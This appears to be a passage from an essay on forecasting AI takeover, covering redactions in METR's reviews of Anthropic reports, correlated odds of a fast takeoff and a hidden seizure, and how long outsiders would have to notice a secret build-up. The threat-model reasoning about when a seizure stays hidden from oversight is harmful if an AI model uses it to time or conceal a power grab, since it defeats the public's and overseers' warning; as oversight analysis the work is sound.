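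Redactions make it harder to tell what a report's omissions mean. METR had the right to disclose that its findings depended on evidence Anthropic had redacted, so readers at least know that something is missing. Without that right, a report from which a company had removed the worst findings would look the same as one that never had any. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that, because of the redactions, the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal. Less extreme omissions can mislead too. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that Anthropic's August report would have been more informative if it had called the speed-up roughly twofold instead of less than twofold.

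People also tend to estimate takeoff speed and the visibility of a seizure separately, then combine the estimates as if they were independent. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to a fast takeoff and a 40% chance that preparations for a seizure stay hidden until too late. Multiplying these gives a 12% chance of both. But if preparations would stay hidden in 80% of fast takeoffs, the chance of both is 24%.

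There is good reason to expect such a link, because a company that improves its AI very quickly will have unreleased systems much further ahead of its public ones. Unreleased models already affect the estimates for Anthropic. Infobae reports that the document Anthropic published with Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and that METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included newer models the company had not released. The difference is small so far, but it would grow if the internal models pulled further ahead.

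In the secret build-up, suppose the first sign is the company's next report, due at the end of month 4. If the build-up takes six months, that leaves a window of 60 days. If it takes three months and the report date stays the same, the window disappears rather than halving, because the report comes out a month after the point of no return.

Speed can also make a seizure easier to see. A company that tried to build in three months what normally takes years would have to order huge amounts of machinery and electricity and hire many workers, and its suppliers would notice. A sudden jump in what AI can do is also harder to dismiss than a slow trend. In a fast takeoff, outsiders are likely to see the construction but not the software progress, so they may learn more from companies' orders for power and equipment than from the models they release.
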